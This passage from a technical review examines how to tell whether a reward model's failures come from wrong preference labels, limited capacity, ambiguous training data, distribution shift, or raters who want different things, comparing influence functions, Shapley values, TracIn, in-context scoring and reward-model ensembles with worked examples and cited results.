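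Li and colleagues offer three explanations. Two of these are that the model may not have converged, as Wu and colleagues also argue, and that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost proportional to the identity matrix, so the computationally intensive methods measure little more than gradient similarity. They prove that the difference between the damped inverse and a scaled identity matrix is small when the Hessian has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions. But the difference can still be large in those directions. For example, where the curvature is ten times the damping, the damped inverse is one-eleventh of what the identity approximation gives.

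Evidence from a reward model is mixed. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found that removing the pairs that gradient similarity rated most harmful was about as useful as removing random pairs, while the full influence scores did slightly better. Gradient similarity worked better for finding the most helpful pairs. They suggest that curvature matters mainly around harmful pairs, but the two methods' rankings agreed about the worst pairs and disagreed about the best, which is the opposite of what that explanation predicts.

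Li and colleagues' third explanation is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples and on harmless ones moved its parameters by the same distance, but the model answered 91% of harmful requests after training on the harmful examples and less than 1% after training on the harmless ones. This objection seems weak, because an influence score depends on the direction of a parameter change as well as its size. The score multiplies the change by the validation gradient, so two changes of equal size can have very different scores.

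Li and colleagues' experiments also differ from the reward model case because they traced individual answers, whereas Min and colleagues averaged over many validation pairs that shared a bias, which should cancel some of the noise. Both used DataInf, so the contrast suggests that the method's success depends heavily on the task.

#### What high-scoring examples have in common with the query

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. If only the original model got a test item right, it had probably learned the answer from the removed sentences. They then checked whether those sentences had the highest influence scores.

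On average they did, but success varied widely. These are the best results for the largest models, as the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the target:

| Target | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few…" and similar phrases | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexives, such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts | 35% in one dataset, 26% in another |

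A standard keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. For facts learned from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Very short fragments, such as a place and a date, were also common, probably because the researchers had rescaled the gradients to equal length.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". A reward model's high-scoring pairs could similarly share a topic or phrasing with the validation pairs and have good labels, which is another reason to have experts check them.

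Of the methods for computing influence scores, K-FAC, a fuller approximation of the Hessian, was the most consistent, and gradient similarity was the weakest. For some constructions, the scores worked only when the researchers subtracted a sentence's influence on the wrong version of the test item from its influence on the right one. The Bradley-Terry loss already includes such a contrast, since its gradient depends on the difference between two responses. That may make reward models well suited to influence functions, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not test any reward models and used a single random seed.

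*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checks influence rankings by retraining 270 small language models with different groups of sentences removed. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing the most influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. But influence scores may not predict the size of the effect. They can also miss groups of redundant examples, where removing any one makes no difference but removing all of them does.

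### When the method finds no harmful labels

An influence function always ranks some pairs as the most harmful, even in a perfect dataset. The gradients of the training pairs add up to zero at the minimum, so their scores also add up to zero, and some must be positive unless all are zero. In the three-pair example, the scores are −0.5, −0.5 and 1. A null result therefore means that experts find no more errors among the highest-scoring pairs than among random ones, or that correcting them does not improve the model.

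It is tempting to conclude that the labels are fine and the model is too limited. But several other explanations fit equally well:

- The training data may lack the pairs that the model needed. An influence function can score only pairs that exist.
- The validation set may have the same bias as the training labels, or come from too different a source.
- The harm may be spread over thousands of pairs, each with a small effect.
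- The approximation may be too poor to find the harmful labels.

Damping can hide the influence of the labels that the model has learned best, so a thoroughly learned bias could look harmless. Suppose a simplified reward model has one parameter that represents the raters' bias, and every training pair contains that bias. If the model gives each biased label a probability of 99%, each pair's gradient is only 0.01. The curvature is also about 0.01, so the exact formula, which divides the gradient by the curvature, gives an effect on the parameter of about 1. Adding damping of 0.01 halves that effect, and damping of 0.1 reduces it to 0.09. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, gives 0.01.

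An experiment by Fein and Aranguiz-Dias produced an ambiguous result. They trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, and scored the pairs against 100 validation pairs. Removing the 10% with the most harmful scores raised accuracy on 1,000 test pairs by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. The gain may have been small because the labels were mostly right, or because the model was too small. To save computing power, the researchers had also removed the posts that the summaries described, so the model lacked the information to assess whether a summary was accurate, which neither better labels nor a larger model would have fixed.

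Developers can rule out some of these explanations by planting label errors of the suspected kind, as Min and colleagues did. If influence functions miss the planted errors, their failure to find real ones is not evidence that the labels are sound. If they find the planted errors but experts see nothing wrong with the real labels they flag, that kind of error becomes a less likely cause. Other label errors, missing data and a capacity limit all remain possible. Telling the last two apart still requires training on more pairs and training larger models.

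## What do other ways of scoring training examples add?

Influence functions start from a finished model. Other methods average over many possible training sets, follow the training run, compare each label with those of similar examples, or check whether several reward models agree with it. Some need less compute, and some avoid the assumption that training reached a minimum. But many score a label by how well it fits the rest of the dataset, so they tend to miss errors that recur throughout it.

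### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Applying it to training data means adding the examples one at a time in some order, retraining the model after each addition, and recording how much its performance changes. An example's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

The earlier reward model has one parameter and three training pairs. Pairs A and B are labelled correctly, and pair C has a flipped label. Performance here is accuracy on one validation pair with a trusted label. The model ranks that pair correctly if it has trained on more correct labels than flipped ones, ranks it wrongly if more were flipped, and guesses if the numbers are equal.

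| Order of addition | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| B, A, C | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| B, C, A | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| C, A, B | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| C, B, A | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.42 | +0.42 | −0.33 |

Before rounding, the three values add up to 0.5, which is the total improvement in accuracy from guessing to always being right. C's Shapley value reveals its harm because it includes C's effect on smaller sets, where C lowers accuracy. Removing C from the full set would leave accuracy unchanged, because A and B outvote it. If the validation label were flipped too, all three values would change sign.

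Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, tested the idea on three datasets with mislabelled examples, using a different kind of model for each. Inspecting examples in order from lowest value to highest uncovered the wrong labels quickly. Ranking examples by the effect of removing each one alone worked only about as well as inspecting them in random order for two of the three models.

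Calculating exact Shapley values is infeasible for any real dataset, because a set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets and each needs its own training run. Even 20 examples would need more than a million runs. Ghorbani and Zou instead add examples in randomly sampled orders, and stop each pass once further examples barely change the model's performance. This still takes far too many training runs for a large reward model.

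A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training and copies the labels of the most similar training examples. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, proved that sorting the examples by similarity is enough to compute every Shapley value exactly for this classifier, and ran their algorithms on up to 10 million examples. A later version by Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, was better at finding mislabelled examples on most datasets. However, these values describe the nearest-neighbour classifier, and a reward model may learn something else from the same pairs.

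### Following the training run

TracIn, a method from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, needs only one training run. A training step on pair i with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η∇ℓᵢ, which lowers the validation loss by about η∇L_val · ∇ℓᵢ. TracIn adds up these reductions. Developers usually save only some versions of the model during training, called checkpoints, so the practical formula adds one term for each checkpoint t:

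TracIn(i) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L_val(θₜ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ).

A positive score means the pair helped, the opposite of the sign convention above for influence functions. In the three-pair example, with checkpoints at θ = 0 and θ = 0.69 and a learning rate of 1, each correct pair scores 0.36 and the flipped pair scores −0.47.

TracIn needs no inverse Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum, so it suits reward models trained for a single pass over the data. But its scores depend on which checkpoints are used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only a few checkpoints may make the scores less accurate. In an image experiment by Garima and colleagues, an early checkpoint turned up more mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one turned up more mislabelled trucks.

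To test the method on label errors, Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to plausible wrong ones. They then ranked the images by self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss. The top fifth of this ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for a ranking by influence functions.

### Comparing a label with its neighbours

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, avoid training altogether. Their method uses a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. For preference pairs, it works as follows:

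1. Find the 15 pairs whose prompts are most similar to the prompt of the pair under test.
2. Show the model the pair and record the log-probability it gives to the recorded label. Repeat this 15 times, each time first showing one neighbour with its own label, and record the change.
3. Average the 15 changes. Subtract the mean of these averages within the pair's neighbourhood and divide by their standard deviation.
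4. Flag the pairs whose scores are furthest from the dataset's median in either direction.
5. Match each flagged pair with a "twin", the neighbour that lowered the probability of its label most. An AI arbitrator reads both and decides whether either label is wrong.

A very low score means the neighbours contradict the label. In HH-RLHF, the model typically gave such labels a probability of about 17% before seeing a neighbour and 4% after. A very high score is also suspicious, because the model typically gave these labels a probability of only 2.5% at first, which left a lot of room for a neighbour to raise it.

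The method is called "first-order" because it tests neighbours one at a time instead of in every combination. On 200 records from HelpSteer2, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 with Shapley values estimated from many combinations, while nearest-neighbour Shapley values had no correlation with those estimates. This shows that the method measures an example's value in a prompt, which may differ from its value in training.

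HelpSteer2 has ratings instead of preference labels, so Song and colleagues adapted the method. They flagged top-rated responses that, when shown as examples, made other top-rated responses less probable. They then matched each one with similar low-rated responses. In one match, both responses invented research, but one was rated 4, the top rating, and the other was rated 1.

| Data | Errors among flagged cases | Errors among random controls | Ratio |
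|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 25.7% (18 of 70) | 5.7% (4 of 70) | 4.5 |
| HH-RLHF training set | 32.4% of 8,485 | 14.9% of 1,490 | 2.2 |

The HelpSteer2 ratio is based on only 22 errors, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 13. The HH-RLHF ratio is more precise, but the control rate suggests that most errors are outside the flagged pairs. If the arbitrator would fault 15% of all 160,800 training pairs, that is about 24,000 labels, and the flagged pairs contain only 2,750 of them. The scores can help choose which labels to check first, but checking only the flagged pairs would miss most of the errors.

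Scoring the HH-RLHF training set took 9.7 hours on an A100 chip, plus 8,500 calls to the arbitrator. Song and colleagues project that TracIn would take 100.5 hours with three checkpoints, and that Shapley values would take at least 2,600 hours with just 100 training runs.

A simpler score, though, was better at identifying the confirmed errors. Ranking pairs by the model's loss partway through DPO training gave an AUC of 0.706, compared with 0.657 for the in-context score. Song and colleagues consider the need for a training run a drawback, because they want to audit data before training. But a developer investigating a faulty reward model has already trained one, so starting with its loss on each pair takes less work.

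### What repairing the labels achieved

Song and colleagues then trained the same language model with DPO on four versions of the data. A DPO-trained model implies a reward for each response, and reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward.

| Training data | Original test labels | Repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 68.45% | 69.18% |
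| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% |
| Flagged pairs deleted without arbitration | 68.79% | 69.71% |
| Confirmed errors reversed, or deleted if both labels in a match were wrong | 68.96% | 69.77% |

The best repair gained 0.5–0.6 points, but each figure comes from one run. Another run on the repaired data, with an older version of the training software, gained only 0.1 points on the original labels and 0.3 on the repaired ones. When the researchers continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds for each version of the data, the average gain on the repaired test was 0.15 points. The improvement was more reliable on the 142 test pairs whose labels they had reversed. It averaged 3.6 points there, and every run on repaired data beat every run on uncleaned data.

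We would expect only a small overall gain, because the repair changed just 2.4% of the training labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, researchers had to swap at least 16% of the labels in the same dataset to halve the average gap between a reward model's scores for chosen and rejected responses. A gain this small therefore doesn't show that the remaining errors come from a capacity limit.

Late in training on the uncleaned data, the model agreed with the labels on 41% of the confirmed errors, 64% of the cleared pairs (those whose labels the arbitrator accepted) and 71% of a clean sample. The cleared pairs were therefore harder to learn than ordinary ones, and some may have correct labels that the model was too limited to fit.

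### What does "confirmed" mean?

Song and colleagues also audited the HH-RLHF test set. They flagged 450 of its 8,552 pairs, and one arbitrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmed 191 wrong labels among these pairs and their twins. In one pair, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The response labeled as better suggests trying to drive as a test, while the other suggests a bus or an Uber.

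Few cases are that clear. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same pairs as Gemini, any two arbitrators agreed on 60–68% of them, and all three agreed on 48%. Gemini found an error in 38% of the matched pairs, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. Two arbitrators giving random verdicts at those rates would agree on 54–57% of pairs, so the actual agreement is not much better than chance.

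Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in strictness, but the arbitrators must also disagree about which labels are wrong. If they ranked the labels in the same order and differed only in their cutoff for calling a label wrong, Gemini would also flag every error that Claude found, and the two would agree on about 87% of pairs.

At least two arbitrators confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38, so more than a third of the original 191 rest on Gemini's verdict alone. Gemini also changed its answer on 9 of the 99 training matches it judged again.

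Three language models disagreed with the label on 73–83% of the 191 pairs, compared with about 37% of the whole test set. They disagreed on 87–95% of the 38 unanimous errors. The method tends to flag labels to which a language model already assigns low probability, so these results are weaker support than they seem. The three models also rejected 53–61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the models and arbitrators may share the same assumptions.

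No person checked any of these verdicts. A "confirmed" error is a label that an AI model would reverse when instructed to put harmlessness above helpfulness. A rater who chose the more helpful response could have correctly followed a different standard. The 38 unanimous cases are good candidates for repair, while those with a single vote need expert review.

### Voting by reward models

An older method, from 2024, scores labels with an ensemble of reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues trained ten models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's and averaged the difference over the ten models to get what they call the preference strength. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they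 had trained on the label. In one such pair, with a strength of −5.86, the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying for a test.

GPT-4's judgements of the validation pairs supported the scores. They matched the recorded label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54% of pairs with strength near zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength.

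The researchers next divided the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths and retrained, the new models did about as well as those trained on ordinary pairs.

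This flip-and-retrain check is partly circular. The lowest tenths contain the labels that contradict what the models learned from the whole dataset, so reversing them makes them agree with the validation labels, which come from the same source. If most raters favoured impressive but irrelevant citations, the labels from the few raters who didn't would score lowest, and reversing those correct labels would also raise validation accuracy. GPT-4's judgements are better evidence because they come from outside the dataset.

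The published version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), shows that a useful correction can look harmful when evaluated against the original labels. An ordinary reward model peaked higher than models trained with corrected labels on the original validation labels, but not on labels from GPT-4.

Later work is less favourable to reversing labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained a language model on each cleaned dataset and had a separate reward model score its responses. These are the average scores for four of the methods and for the uncleaned data:

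| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Ensemble trained on the same data, pairs removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Ensemble trained on the same data, labels reversed | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote of six public reward models, pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote of six public reward models, labels reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

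Removing pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the public reward models had rejected. Many had vague prompts or two poor responses, which reversing the label does not fix, and others had correct labels. Song and colleagues got slightly better results from reversing than from deleting, perhaps because they reversed only labels that an arbitrator had rejected.

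The public reward models also did better than the ensemble trained on the same data. They had learned from other sources, so they would not necessarily share the dataset's errors. But they may share preferences with the reward model that scored the results. Yeh and Li also had no verified labels, so they could not count correct detections and false alarms.

When researchers plant the label errors themselves, they can count how many a method catches and how many clean pairs it wrongly flags. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that gives suspicious pairs less weight during training. With up to 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback flipped at random, the method flagged only 30–31% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the clean ones. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, fewer than four in ten flagged labels are wrong. Random flips should be the easiest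 errors to find, because they don't form a pattern that the model can learn.

### Why consistent errors escape

The methods differ mainly in what they compare a label with:

| Method | Basis for comparison | What it detects best |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, or TracIn with a validation set | Validation labels | Labels that make the model worse on those pairs |
| TracIn self-influence | The other training labels | Isolated errors |
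| In-context scoring | Labels of similar prompts, and the language model's own expectations | Contradictions between similar pairs |
| Ensemble trained on the same data | The dataset's general pattern | Exceptions to that pattern |
| Public reward models | Preferences learned elsewhere | Labels that depart from those preferences |

Suppose a reward model with one parameter trains on a group of equivalent pairs, and a share q of their labels are wrong. At the minimum of the training loss, the model gives the better response a probability of 1 − q. Preference strength is then ln((1 − q)/q) for a correct label and −ln((1 − q)/q) for a wrong one. Self-influence, calculated with the influence function formula, is q/(1 − q) for a correct label and (1 − q)/q for a wrong one. When more than half the labels are wrong, correct labels therefore have negative preference strength and higher self-influence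 than wrong ones.

| Share of labels wrong | Strength of a wrong label | Strength of a correct label | Self-influence of a wrong label | Self-influence of a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | +2.2 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | +2.2 | −2.2 | 0.11 | 9 |

Both scores pick out the errors when 10% of the labels in a group are wrong. When 90% are wrong, they pick out the correct labels instead, so a developer who reversed the flagged labels would make those wrong too. If every label in the group is wrong, none of them stands out.

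In-context scoring has the same weakness. If all the pairs in a neighbourhood have the same kind of wrong label, each one makes the others' labels more probable by a similar amount. The third step removes this shared effect by subtracting the neighbourhood's average. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the remaining differences between the pairs, but these do not reveal the shared error. Even if the language model rates every one of these labels as implausible, the normalisation hides that too. The arbitrator reads only the flagged pairs and their twins, so it will probably miss most of these labels.

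Like influence functions, Shapley values and TracIn can expose a consistent labeling error if the validation labels are free of it. Public reward models can expose such an error if they don't share it. A random control sample, like the one in the expert check, is more direct because it can catch wrong labels that don't look unusual.

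## Which failures come from neither a limited model nor wrong labels?

A reward model can train on correct labels, have enough capacity to fit them, and still give high scores to bad responses. This can happen when more than one rule fits the training pairs, or when the language model starts to write responses unlike those that people labelled. Failures are harder to classify when people want different things, or when either the raters or the reward model lacks information that the other has.

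### Training pairs that fit several rules

Suppose that in every training pair, the better response is one unit more accurate and also one unit longer. A reward model gives a points per unit of accuracy and b points per unit of length, so the score difference is always a + b. A model with a = 2 and b = 0 predicts the labels as well as one with a = 0 and b = 2. Held-out pairs from the same source cannot distinguish the two, and both have zero error in all three parts of the earlier split. The two models rank responses differently only when the shorter response is more accurate, and the data contain no such pair.

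Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem with simulated robots. They use "reward misidentification" to mean that a learned reward has low test error but leads to poor behaviour when a system trains on it. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements. They trained a small neural network on these pairs, then trained one robot policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) on the network's scores and another on the true reward.

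| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The labels were correct, and test accuracy was close to training accuracy, so the network had not merely memorised its pairs. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so poor policy training did not explain the failures either. The same comparison can show that the reward model is not at fault. In a running task with the largest dataset, the learned reward was higher for the successful policy, and Tien and colleagues attribute the poor result there to the policy's training.

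The feeding task shows how the wrong rule arises. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in one direction almost always brought it closer. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and gave its highest scores when the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head.

#### Changing the inputs, the capacity and the labels

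Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. In the arm task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Removing the irrelevant inputs drastically improved the arm's behaviour but raised test accuracy only slightly. The same change did not help in the feeding task, because the true reward there depends on the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

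Adding capacity did not reliably fix the failures. Performance improved steadily with network size only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. In the arm task, performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. In one comparison, the larger network's learned reward was closer to the true reward on the training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it in the situations that the trained policy reached (0.707 against 0.598).

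Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect raters, including one who flipped 10% of labels at random and one who chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. The second rater mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and the resulting reward model was at least as accurate on the test as one trained on perfect labels. When the correct labels fit several rules almost equally well, a few wrong labels may be enough to change which one the model learns. Wrong labels can therefore worsen this kind of failure, though it also occurs without them.

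The scratching task fits the category less well. The policy still failed after the researchers added data, enlarged the network, removed irrelevant inputs, and provided perfect labels and all the necessary information. It improved greatly only when they added an input that recorded whether a scratch had succeeded. The network apparently could not learn this feature on its own, which is closer to a capacity limit.

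#### Finding out whether the data can separate the rules

Text has the same problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that nobody can separate the effects of two features that always occur together, and that separating strongly correlated features takes a lot of data. For example, questions about work tend to get formal answers, so a reward model may confuse the topic with the tone. Response length probably caused a similar difficulty for the legal reward model described earlier.

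A developer can test for this by writing pairs that break the suspected correlation, such as short accurate answers against long inaccurate ones, and having trusted raters label them. If the reward model fails on these pairs, the developer can add new pairs like them to the training data and retrain the same model. Success shows that the model could learn the intended rule but that the original pairs were also consistent with other rules. Failure is harder to interpret. In one experiment, Tien and colleagues added correctly labelled comparisons involving the current policy's own behaviour for 50 rounds, and optimizing the reward model still led the policy to the wrong behaviour.

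Raters can also supply the missing information directly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds the rater's reason to each comparison and reports that this makes a reward model much less likely to rely on irrelevant features.

### Responses unlike the labelled ones

Developers usually collect labels on responses from an early version of the language model. Reinforcement learning then changes what the model writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, stresses that a reward model's good predictions on the original responses do not guarantee good predictions on the new ones.

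Suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, and a reward model can only score a response by multiplying its length by a constant. The labelled responses have 50 to 150 words, so the model learns a positive constant and ranks every pair correctly. After reinforcement learning, the responses have 250 to 400 words, and the same model ranks every pair wrongly. If developers label the new responses and retrain the model on them, it learns a negative constant and ranks every pair of them correctly.

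Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited labels do not solve this problem. With more labels on the original responses, training approaches the best model for those responses, which is generally not the best model for the new responses. Their argument assumes that no model of the given kind matches the true preference everywhere, so capacity still matters. In the example, a model that could represent both the rise and the fall would need only one set of labels, provided some of the labelled responses were long.

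#### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues correct for the change without collecting new labels. They retrain the reward model on the original pairs, but give more weight to pairs that the current language model would be likely to produce. If p is the original language model and q the current one, the weight of a pair is

w = [q(chosen) × q(rejected)] / [p(chosen) × p(rejected)].

The prompts and the raters' preferences are assumed to stay the same, so they cancel out of the ratio. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The weighted loss, averaged over all possible pairs from the original model, equals the average unweighted loss on pairs from the current model. This equality holds as long as the original model could have written every response the current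 one writes.

With a finite number of pairs N, the corrected reward model is not perfect. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its loss on the current model's responses exceeds the lowest loss possible for its class by at most

4W·ℜ + W·C·√((2/N) ln(2/δ)).

Here W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, and ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily models of this class can fit random labels on N pairs. For suitable classes, both terms shrink to zero as N grows. But W multiplies both terms, and the second shrinks only as 1/√N, so offsetting a tenfold increase in W takes 100 times as many pairs.

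W can be enormous for text. If the current model makes every token 10% more likely, a response of 106 tokens becomes about 24,000 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 600 million. In their language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns 600 million into about 1.02. They acknowledge that flattening reintroduces some bias, so the bound does not cover the version they used.

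That version still worked well. A large gold reward model labelled the summary it scored higher in each pair as the better one, so the training labels matched the target. The researchers then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The gold model scored its summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% with their method, averaged over three runs.

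Part of this gain came from a different change. The new method also changes the drift penalty, which now compares the language model with its version at the start of each stage instead of with the original. In a separate comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after one retraining of the reward model and 71.7% after two, so the result is only modest evidence that reweighting repaired the reward model.

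Clearer evidence comes from a small artificial problem, where Ackermann and colleagues used a reward model with four hidden units and did not flatten the weights. The model's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the labelled data. Retraining with the weights made it more accurate near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

#### Labelling fresh responses

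The most direct test for distribution shift is to sample pairs of responses from the current language model, have people label them, and compare the reward model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on the old ones. But accuracy can also drop because a trained model's responses may be similar to one another and so harder to rank. To check for this, developers can train a second reward model of the same kind on some of the new labels. If it does well on the remaining new pairs, the old reward model's problem was its training distribution. If it also does badly, the new pairs may be noisier or beyond what the model can learn.

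The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists warning signs that take less work to check, including changes in the distribution of scores, growing disagreement among automated checkers, and responses that get unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks.

A comparison across datasets, like the one by Le and colleagues, is a less precise test because the datasets differ in their judging standards as well as their responses.

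### People who want different things

Raters may disagree because they have different preferences, not because any of them is mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators chose different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting disagreements where everyone had at most a slight preference. The HelpSteer2 figure includes pairs with high disagreement, which are usually removed from that dataset.

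The researchers sorted samples of these pairs by the cause of the disagreement. A pair could have several causes, and the most common ones were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and it is easy to see why people would disagree. Sorting the causes of disagreement also took judgement. Three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately, with a kappa of almost 0.6.

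Standard reward models' scores do not reflect such disagreement. One model trained on HelpSteer2 predicted ratings on a five-point scale. Its ratings for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they clearly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most called it a tie.

#### Label error or a limit of the model?

The minority's labels could reasonably be called errors. If the developers have decided that answers should be short unless the user asks for detail, a label that favours a needlessly long answer differs from the target preference. Clearer instructions would make such labels less common. Some disagreements also arise because one rater missed a factual mistake that another noticed, and the resulting label is an error by any sensible standard.

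But many developers have made no such decision. Suppose 60% of users want the short answer, 40% want the long one, and every label correctly records what its rater wants. A reward model that gives each response one score can match only one group's preference. Neither a larger network nor more careful raters would change this, but the model could fit the same labels if it also received the user's identity as input.

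A single score may not even follow the majority. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a result that ignoring differences between users amounts to a Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win across all comparisons. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A wins 55% of its comparisons. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 72.5%. If every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, although most people prefer A and no label is wrong.

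Reward models can also fail when users write their own prompts. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward jargon in answers to specialised questions, even when a patient is asking. Assigning prompts to raters at random would prevent this error, but experts and patients would still prefer different answers.

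When annotators disagree about responses that differ in length, format or taste, a single score's inability to represent conflicting preferences is a more convincing diagnosis than wrong labels, unless the developers have chosen a standard. If they call dissenting labels errors without choosing one, they make the majority's taste the target preference by default.

*Diverging Preferences* also tried a different form of reward model, which predicts a distribution of scores for each response, such as a mean and a variance, and learns from every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. When the researchers treated a small score difference as a sign of disagreement, ordinary models were slightly worse than guessing at identifying the clearly divided pairs, with AUCs of 0.40–0.49. The new models reached 0.58–0.65 but still missed many divided pairs. Most of them predicted individual choices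 about as accurately as the ordinary models.

Developers can test whether raters really disagree by having the same people judge the same pairs twice, a few weeks apart. If each person mostly repeats their own choices but differs from the others, the disagreement is probably real, whereas frequent changes suggest random error. Developers can also point out any factual mistakes to the raters and see whether the disagreement disappears. Another test is to retrain the reward model with information about each rater as an extra input. If it then predicts new choices by the same raters better, the raters differ in a way the single score did not capture.

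### Information that one side lacks

A reward model may not receive everything the raters saw. If raters read a whole conversation but the model receives only the last message, it may give similar scores to two responses that differ greatly in quality. This happened in the earlier experiment in which the model scored summaries without the original posts.

Tien and colleagues tested the effect in the feeding task by removing information about the food from the reward model's input. The policy trained on that model's scores brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model's input included the food. A policy whose own input also lacked this information succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the information was needed to learn what counted as success but not to do the task.

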